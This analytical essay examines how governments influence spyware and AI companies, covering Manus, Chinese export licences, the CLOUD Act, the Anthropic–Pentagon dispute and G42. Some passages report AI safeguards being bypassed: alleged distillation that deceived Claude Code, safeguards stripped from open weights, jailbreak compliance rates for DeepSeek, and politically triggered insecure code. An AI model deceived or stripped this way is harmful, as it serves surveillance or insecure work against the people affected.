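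The Italian government was a confirmed customer of the Israeli spyware company Paragon. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that someone had targeted them with Paragon's program, Graphite. They included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site, and activists who rescue migrants at sea. A parliamentary committee found that Italy's intelligence services had lawfully used Graphite against two of the activists, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, but found no evidence that they had used it against Cancellato. Citizen Lab later confirmed that Graphite had infected the phone of one of Cancellato's colleagues.

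Paragon said it had offered the Italian authorities a way to check whether their system had been used on Cancellato, and that it ended its contracts when they declined. Italian officials said the check would have exposed secret information and that the two sides had parted by agreement. The company's offer undercuts the claim that a seller can never find out what its customers do. Yet Paragon could not make its customer answer, and Cancellato still does not know who targeted him.

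The Chinese government acted more like an employer towards i-Soon, a private hacking contractor. In February 2024 someone published the company's contracts, product manuals and staff chats online. The documents showed that i-Soon hacked foreign governments and dissidents for Chinese police, intelligence and military bodies. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight people from i-Soon and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. They alleged that the company billed Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. None of the ten was in custody when the charges became public, and Chinese officials rejected the accusations.

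NSO says its customers choose the targets and run the software, whereas i-Soon's own staff did much of the hacking. A state's order for the contents of a particular mailbox looks much like an instruction to hack it, which makes that intrusion easier to connect to the state. But prosecutors also alleged that i-Soon hacked some victims on its own initiative and tried to sell what it had stolen. Those intrusions would be harder to attribute to China, even though it was the intended buyer.

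### What the controls have done to the trade

Export controls work best when the government running them wants fewer sales. In November 2021, weeks after the American blacklisting, Israel reportedly cut the list of countries eligible for its cyber exports from 102 to 37. Licensing had not prevented the earlier sales to abusive governments, because the ministry that vetted buyers was part of a government that valued its friendships with them. Greece's licence for exports to Madagascar shows that European rules do not remove the problem either.

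American pressure had a larger effect on NSO. The blacklisting made suppliers and lenders wary, and the company came close to defaulting on its debts. It survived, and governments have kept using its Pegasus spyware. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that Citizen Lab confirmed forensically. The expertise also moved elsewhere. *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) describes the AI and cybersecurity ventures that NSO's former chief executive, Shalev Hulio, went into with old colleagues.

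The US government has also been inconsistent. It acquired Pegasus, apparently for testing, before it blacklisted NSO. In 2023 President Joe Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had abused, and in 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Dilian and others connected with Intellexa. At the end of 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three of them. Berger cites reports that US immigration authorities have obtained Graphite, and Paragon has reportedly shaped its business to suit American law and interests. The restrictions therefore seem to have rewarded companies that the US government finds acceptable, which gives companies an incentive to behave better but leaves the trade in place.

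Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on rules for the sale and use of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 governments backed a code of practice that covers their own purchases, oversight of their agencies, export controls and help for victims. The code is voluntary, like the Montreux Document on private military companies, and Israel was not among its first supporters. The provisions on purchases are the most useful because governments can refuse a supplier with a bad record without waiting for its home state to act, though a government that wants to spy on its opponents has no reason to apply them.

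## AI companies from China selling abroad

Chinese AI companies sell into markets where Huawei's assurances have already failed. Some have tried redomiciling, or moving their legal seat to another country, often while staff, technology or owners stay behind. Singapore is a popular destination, and critics call the practice "Singapore-washing". Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute on China, says in Forster and Kua's *How China block of AI deal could stop 'Singapore-washing'* (2026) that companies do this to gain foreign funding, lighter regulation and customers who might avoid an openly Chinese brand. An executive at the data company Bright Data told Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, that some Chinese companies also need an office and local staff in Singapore to do business abroad because China restricts AI researchers' travel.

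### Manus and the sale that Beijing reversed

Butterfly Effect started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet, writes reports and does other tasks for users. The American venture capital firm Benchmark invested in the company in a $75 million funding round, and the US Treasury raised questions about the investment. Almost immediately afterwards, in the summer of 2025, the company moved to Singapore, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). It laid off staff in China and removed its Chinese online presence, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Beijing reportedly approved the move.

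Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Manus for about $2 billion on 29 December 2025. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Minghao Sun, an AI strategy adviser, writes in Asia Times that on 25 March the authorities barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China after a meeting at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. On 27 April the commission prohibited the purchase on national security grounds and ordered the parties to undo it. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" but prepared to reverse it.

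*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta cut off Manus's access to its data systems in June. That month Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In July the plan was for Manus to stay in Singapore, with Tencent as the largest buyer but still a minority shareholder and Benchmark no longer involved, according to *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (Bi, 2026), citing the Financial Times. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other earlier shareholders had bought the company back by August. In October Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

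The move to Singapore gave Manus a new base, a less Chinese image and a route to an American buyer. It is less clear whether its legal seat moved too. Chang said in April that nobody outside the company knew whether it had changed its registration, while Ang describes Manus as legally a Singapore company that kept a presence in China. Either way, engineers had developed the technology in China, and Beijing still had power over the founders.

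Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks that Chinese regulators asked where the early research took place, who built the product and whether the sale would transfer Chinese know-how to Meta. Relocating the company does not change the answers to these questions. The intervention also made Manus look more Chinese, because its best-known American investor left and much of the new funding came from investors with long ties to China.

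Many observers concluded that Beijing had asserted control over a company that was really leaving China. According to Sun, China lets companies use Singapore "as a launch pad, but not as an exit ramp". Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks Beijing wanted to set a precedent and cared less about how completely the parties could undo the deal. Other companies seem to have taken the warning seriously. Semafor cites a report by The Information that Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were considering dismantling their overseas holding structures.

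Semafor also presents a simpler explanation, that Manus and Meta mishandled one deal. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, says companies are supposed to plan such a relocation as a long-term strategy, and that Manus left it to the last minute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called the sale "quite bold", because anyone in the field would have known it risked angering Beijing.

The order of events supports part of each reading. Beijing reportedly approved the company's move to Singapore and intervened only after an American competitor had bought it, and the company kept operating from Singapore afterwards. That looks more like a rule against selling AI capability to American rivals than a ban on leaving China. But this should give foreign customers little reassurance, because a government that can reverse a completed sale has power over even careful companies.

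The case also gives separate evidence on whether a company wants to be independent of its government and whether it can be, two questions that Huawei's customers could not tell apart. The sale to Meta is good evidence that Manus wanted independence, because a company that meant to serve Beijing would hardly have agreed to it. The sale was then reversed, which is good evidence that Manus could not become independent.

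Under international law, China is responsible for the order and the travel ban because its own agencies imposed them. This does not make it responsible for everything Manus's software does for customers abroad. A claimant could use the case to show how much influence China had over the company, but would still have to show that China used that influence in the conduct that caused the harm.

American AI companies also have to decide whether to treat a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary as separate from its parent. According to a July 2026 report, OpenAI and Google served Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list of firms with links to the Chinese military. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, so it does not by itself make such sales illegal. A supplier that refuses customers in China but accepts their Singapore subsidiaries is treating the subsidiaries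 as separate customers. Beijing, by contrast, refused to treat Manus as separate from China.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses from countries where it does not offer its models, including China. The rule applies wherever a company is registered, but it could still miss one whose founders and engineers live in Beijing if most of its shareholders are not Chinese.

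### DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance compared

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, has the most visible state funding of these four companies. It grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and several city governments' investment funds bought stakes before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, listed in Hong Kong a day later. Its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, and its best-known outside shareholders are private companies such as Alibaba and the games developer miHoYo. DeepSeek was harder to examine when it became famous in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had financed it through a hedge fund, so it had no outside investors to question it and had published no prospectus.

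ByteDance, which created TikTok, says international investors own about 60 percent of its parent company, also in the Cayman Islands. A fund with links to the Chinese state holds 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, a stake that came with the right to appoint one of three directors. ByteDance says it needed this arrangement to obtain a news licence and that the arrangement does not affect its business outside China. The size of a stake is therefore a poor measure of influence, since a 1 percent holder with a board seat can take part in decisions, while a city fund with a much larger holding in Zhipu may only want a profit.

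The four companies differ least in how far China can legally compel them. All of them employ engineers in China, who are subject to the National Intelligence Law even if the parent company is in the Cayman Islands. The companies differ more in what the government could obtain by ordering them to cooperate. DeepSeek tells users in its privacy policy that it stores their data in China. TikTok's American users now deal with a majority American-owned joint venture, formed in early 2026, in which ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. ByteDance still licenses the recommendation algorithm to the venture, so the separation is clearer for data than for technology.

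DeepSeek has also denied that a host country has any authority over it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection regulator asked how DeepSeek handled personal data. The companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, although Italians could download the app. The regulator then ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. For an Italian user, that reply mattered more than any statement about Beijing, because the companies were refusing to be accountable to the local authorities at all.

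Zhipu differs from MiniMax most clearly in its contracts and customers. Zhipu reported in its prospectus that more than four-fifths of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from installing models on customers' own systems. It has also offered to help foreign governments build national AI systems. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

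MiniMax earned more than 70 percent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, much of it from consumer apps such as Talkie, where users chat with invented characters, and Hailuo, which generates videos. Such a company depends less on the Chinese government as a customer and has more to lose if foreigners think it takes orders from Beijing.

These differences support the view that outsiders overstate Beijing's control. The companies compete with each other for customers and engineers, and most of what they do abroad has an ordinary commercial explanation. If Beijing had controlled Manus closely, it could have stopped the company's sale beforehand instead of reversing a completed deal and keeping two founders in the country. Companies also have some influence on policy. The commerce ministry says it consulted leading companies before proposing new export rules,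 according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

This view is more convincing about how the companies normally behave than about how they would respond to an order. A foreign buyer still has good reason to examine each company separately. Kam proposes a checklist for South-East Asian governments that covers who can direct the company, whether founders or investors have vetoes or informal influence, where the data go and whether staff remain subject to foreign legal duties. She would apply it to any company, Chinese or not, whose structure hides who controls it. MiniMax and Zhipu would probably get different results on this checklist, whereas a ban on all Chinese suppliers would treat them the same.

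### What the Chinese government knew about copied models

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers in a joint advisory of using it to copy American models without permission: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

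According to the agencies, the companies had collected billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams and went through resellers called "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from. DeepSeek allegedly used versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train its R1 and V3 models. MiniMax allegedly used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to develop its own software and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product.

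The agencies wrote that this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a hedged claim about what officials knew. Officials could have learned of the copying from the companies, their own monitoring or the news. Just Security dates one public disclosure of such campaigns to February 2026, so any government following the subject would have known of the allegations after that. To show that officials directed the copying, the agencies would need different evidence, such as an order to copy a particular model or proof that officials supervised the work.

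The rules on attribution require a state to have instructed, directed or controlled a company's conduct, so it is not enough that an official knew about the conduct and did nothing. Knowledge would matter more under a duty of due diligence, but the United States denies that such a duty is binding, so it can make little use of a finding that Chinese officials knew. The United States would also have to show that China had broken an obligation, and it is not obvious that violating an AI company's terms of use breaches any obligation between states.

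News reports can blur these distinctions. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about similar campaigns by entities "principally based in China" (Uren, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) opened by calling the same actors "China-backed", which implies state support, although the memo's phrase describes only their location.

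*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "unfounded accusations or smears". Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". She did not argue that the companies were private and that their conduct was their own affair. Defending their work as a national achievement did little to support their claims of independence. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chan.

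Both sides had political and commercial reasons for what they said. Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) noted that the agencies published their accusations weeks before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The American AI companies that had made similar complaints compete with the accused. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American campaign against distillation to unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. Neither side's motives settle whether the copying took place. Even if every technical allegation is correct, the agencies' statement makes a much weaker case against the Chinese state than against the six companies.

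### Export licences for Chinese AI

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), the draft would ban exports of AI techniques for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI techniques for finding software vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Commerce says that the great majority of AI technology will remain freely exportable and that the rules are not aimed at any country.

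The public could comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies on the day of the announcement. They must state the technology's recipient, destination and purpose, and how much they expect to earn. They must also register when a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China. A start-up that moved its technology to a Singapore parent company would therefore probably have to register at that point, before any sale to an American buyer. This would give Beijing an earlier warning than it had in the Manus case.

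Whether a company would need a licence for a restricted model depends on how it delivers the model. The first two columns below are based on the ministry's answers in Xie and Huang's report, and the third follows from how each kind of product works.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft | Who can stop a harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Installed on a customer's own systems | Licence required | Mainly the customer |
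| Installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible | The developer |
| App, website or programming interface | Outside the controls | The developer |
| Small version on a user's device | Outside the controls | Mainly the user |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence | Whoever runs each copy |

If the draft takes effect, China will have a role in some AI sales similar to Israel's role in sales of Pegasus. If Zhipu wanted to install a restricted model for a foreign interior ministry, it could truthfully say that it had found the customer and negotiated the contract itself, but no longer that its government had no part in the sale. Chinese officials would also have a file naming the buyer and the purpose. Zhipu would probably be more exposed than MiniMax, because Zhipu earns most of its revenue from installations, while people mostly use MiniMax's products over the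 internet.

A licence would not make the sale China's own act, and a rule that covers a whole industry reveals less about one company than the order against Manus did. An automatic licence reveals even less, because the ministry says it will issue these almost as soon as companies apply. Such a licence would show that the state knew about an export, but would be little evidence that officials had considered its dangers. Other governments also license sensitive technology, so a buyer who treats every licence as proof of state control would have to distrust most suppliers of advanced technology.

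The draft also would not have the ministry license services that run on the developer's own computers, although these are the easiest for the home state to supervise. The ministry would therefore create no file on them, and victims of a harmful service of this kind would have to look for evidence at the company, probably on servers in China.

### When nobody can recall the model

DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax have published the weights of some of their models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's knowledge, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a better version but cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

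If a security agency downloads such a model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to compile lists of government critics from their social media posts, the agency's own state is responsible, as it would be if the agency had bought the software. The developer did not choose the agency as a customer, has no contract with it and has no record of what it did. Under the Chinese draft, no official would have examined the agency either. Any claim against the developer would have to concern what it did before releasing the model.

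In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center is part of a government that wants American AI to win foreign customers, but other researchers can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the tests. According to Just Security, copying a model by distillation may also preserve its abilities while weakening its limits on harmful use. A developer that knew of such weaknesses and released the weights anyway would find it harder to place all the blame for harm on the user.

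The developer would argue that the agency deliberately removed the safeguards, so better ones might have made no difference. That argument is strong if a capable agency altered the model, but weaker if an ordinary user ran it unchanged. DeepSeek released R1 under a standard open-source licence that disclaims liability, but the people on the agency's list never agreed to its terms.

Some flaws are already in the weights when the developer publishes them. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had done it on purpose.

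If that explanation is right, a foreign company that suffered a break-in because of such code could complain about DeepSeek's testing. A claim against China would be much weaker, because a rule about political content is not an instruction to write insecure code. If officials had ordered DeepSeek to add the flaw before release, it would be attributable to China, no matter how many people later copied the model. But proof of the order would probably be in DeepSeek's offices, and a developer working under a secrecy law could not safely disclose it.

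The victim's most realistic target is usually the organisation that ran the copy of the model. If that organisation is the victim's own government, open release makes the case harder to prove, because there may be no sales contract, no licence file on the buyer and no record on the developer's servers.

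## AI companies from the United States and the Gulf selling abroad

The US government owns little of the country's AI industry. It took a stake of almost 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but the leading model developers have raised most of their money from private investors and other technology companies. Some of their funding comes from foreign states. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024.

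Contracts and export licences give Washington more influence. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Many foreign data centres need an American licence to get the most advanced chips, although customers abroad can usually use an American model over the internet without one. The government openly promotes these sales through a programme, set up by executive order in July 2025, to export complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. European buyers, however, worry most that Washington could legally compel American companies to cooperate with it.

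### The CLOUD Act and Microsoft's testimony

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant did not apply to emails stored in Ireland. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress overrode that decision by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. A company under American jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps the servers.

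Prosecutors still normally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of messages. A company can ask the judge to cancel the demand, but the Act itself gives it that right only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia. Otherwise the company has to rely on older case law about respecting foreign legal systems. The Act is for criminal investigations. For intelligence, the government uses the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, under which a special court sits in secret and the company usually cannot tell its customer about the demand.

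At a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's explicit consent. PPC Land reported that he could not, but that he said it had never happened. The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys for French schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that Microsoft also repeated its promise to challenge American demands for European data.

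Huawei's founder promised to refuse any such demand, whereas Microsoft's lawyer admitted that the company might have to comply. The admission is more believable than the promise because it was bad for sales. It also applies to every American cloud provider, since it concerns the law rather than Microsoft's policy.

### What a sovereign cloud changes

American providers answer these worries with "sovereign" clouds, whose servers, staff or ownership are harder for the United States to reach. According to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*, Microsoft promises that its Sovereign Public Cloud keeps data in Europe under European law, and that European staff control access while customers control the encryption. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own local companies and managers. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's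 technology. French security certification for such services limits each non-EU shareholder to 24 percent and all of them together to 39 percent.

| Arrangement | What it makes harder | What American law can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and staff in Europe | Routine access from the United States | The data, if the American parent controls the local company |
| Encryption keys held by the customer | Reading stored files | Account records, and data that the service has to decrypt to work on |
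| European owner, American software | Demanding data from the American company | The supply of software, updates and chips |

Encryption protects stored data better than it protects an AI service. A language model has to process a readable version of the question, so the text is unencrypted at least briefly. Some providers confine it to a sealed area of the chip that even their own engineers cannot open. The customer then relies on the chip's designer, which is usually another American company.

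European ownership is the strongest of the three protections against a demand for data, because Google cannot hand over what only Thales's company holds. But the US government could still use sanctions or export controls to stop the updates. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after Donald Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The sanctions were aimed at Khan personally, so it did not matter where the data was kept.

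### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows what can happen when an American supplier refuses its government. The facts below come mostly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin found nearly all of them undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

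On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and threatened to declare it a supply chain risk if it did not. Congress created that label for vendors through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that the two threats contradict each other, because using the Act would imply that the company is essential to national security, while the label would imply that it is a danger.

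Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures and, on 27 August, ruled them unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing. The Pentagon had justified the label with a four-page memorandum that warned of backdoors, but by the time of the ruling it no longer disputed that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military had installed it. The ruling left the Pentagon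 free to choose another supplier.

But Anthropic lost the case in Washington, D.C. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation, citing the "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform national security tasks, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

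The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

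### What the refusal proves

Anthropic risked large losses by refusing, which is a kind of evidence of independence that Huawei could not offer. The company told Lin's court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that it would lose between half and all of its income from military contractors and similar clients. The government replied that the company's valuation had since risen. A refusal that attracts investors or customers costs less than it appears to, so it is weaker evidence of independence. But Anthropic could not have known in February that a judge would suspend the measures within weeks.

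The government's response shows how limited that independence is. Washington did not get Claude on its terms, but it publicly punished Anthropic as a warning to other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. One company's refusal does not stop a government that has several suppliers. Anthropic also kept ties to the state. In April it was discussing its new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly beginning to use the model.

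The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company might not obey its own government, which is the opposite of why foreign governments excluded Huawei. In both cases, the customer feared what the supplier might do to a product that nobody can fully inspect, and neither company could remove that fear by making promises.

For buyers outside the United States, what Anthropic refused matters as much as the refusal itself. Its surveillance limit protects Americans. The policy for the Pentagon's suppliers already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. A French official worried about American spying would learn from the dispute that Anthropic is willing to defy Washington, but not that it would do so to protect the French.

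Even the two limits were only written terms. Anthropic told the court that it cannot see the military's prompts or directly observe how the military uses Claude, and that it has no technical means of enforcing its policy. That evidence helped Anthropic rebut the charge of sabotage, but it would also make it hard for anyone harmed by a military use of Claude to show that the company knew of that use.

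### Two cloud customers in Israel

Microsoft learned how a foreign military customer was using its services mainly from journalists. In August 2025 The Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, largely on servers in the Netherlands. Their sources said the unit had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

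Three months earlier Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or its AI products to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the newspaper reports, Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services by Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

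Smith stressed that Microsoft had not read the customer's files. Its investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages. A supplier that cannot see its customer's data can still tell how much there is, where it is stored and which services process it. Microsoft also had those records in May but did not draw the same conclusion from them then.

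The withdrawal is evidence that Microsoft has a different kind of independence than Anthropic, since it acted against a close American ally without any known order from the US government. The withdrawal changed less for the people on the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept selling Israel other services, including cybersecurity.

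Their contract with Israel may prevent Google and Amazon from doing what Microsoft did. Since 2021 the two companies have shared Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud services. In October 2025 the same three outlets, using leaked finance ministry documents, reported that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if its use of the technology breaks their terms of service.

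They also reported that if a foreign court or agency obtained Israeli data and forbade the company to tell Israel, the company had to signal this secretly by making a payment whose size indicated the country. The amount was based on the country's telephone dialling code, so 1,000 shekels meant the United States (+1) and 3,900 meant Italy (+39). If the company could not reveal even the country, it had to pay 100,000 shekels. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it made them break the law was baseless. It is not publicly known whether either company ever made such a payment. The clause suggests that even one of Washington's closest partners did not trust that an American supplier would be free to inform it, and that it wanted a protection most customers are too small to demand.

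Amazon said it had no visibility into its customers' workloads. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work, but The Intercept reported that Google's own advisers warned before the signing that the company would see very little of what Israel did with the technology. If so, Google can describe what it meant to sell but is poorly placed to vouch for how Israel uses it.

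### The request about cryptography

A government may be able to influence an AI company with a request instead of an order. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after unpublished findings suggested that AI might soon threaten widely used encryption. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

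In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and had since consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The companies did not confirm that they had been asked to pause, and they did not announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This reads like a polite objection, but outsiders cannot tell whether either company complied with any request to pause.

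VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration asked for a pause, that private discussions had begun in the summer, and that it is unclear whether every company agreed. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA then disputed that it had requested a pause and said it was not slowing AI.

There were good reasons for secrecy, since publishing a weakness before anyone can fix it helps attackers. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and for months it knew of flaws in encryption used around the world. In their statement, the companies don't mention telling any other government. A foreign buyer could reasonably conclude that American labs will take their most sensitive discoveries to Washington first, without being legally required to.

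VandeHei also reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". If that is right, the US government has an informal version of the power Israel exercises through spyware licences, but without a published rule or a licence file that a claimant could ask to see.

### G42: leaving China, staying close to Abu Dhabi

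G42, the leading AI company of the United Arab Emirates, makes little effort to look independent of the country's rulers. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The state investment fund Mubadala owns part of G42. In 2019 The New York Times reported that ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a spying tool for the government. The app's makers denied this. Corporate records linked ToTok to G42.

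Washington demanded that G42 become independent of China. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, and American officials feared that advanced chips and know-how would leak through G42 to Beijing. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both the United States and China and was phasing out Chinese hardware. Its investment arm then sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and Brad Smith joined G42's board, under a security agreement the two companies had worked out with the American and Emirati governments.

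G42 is building a data centre complex in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or the equivalent, each to G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The department attached security and reporting conditions to both authorisations.

These conditions protect American technology, but they were not designed to protect people in third countries whose governments buy surveillance systems from G42. Presight, a listed subsidiary of G42, sells data analysis and "smart city" systems to foreign governments, including Kazakhstan's. If such a system helped police find and abuse a protester, the sale of the Chinese shares and Microsoft's seat on the board would not help the victim find out who had approved the deal.

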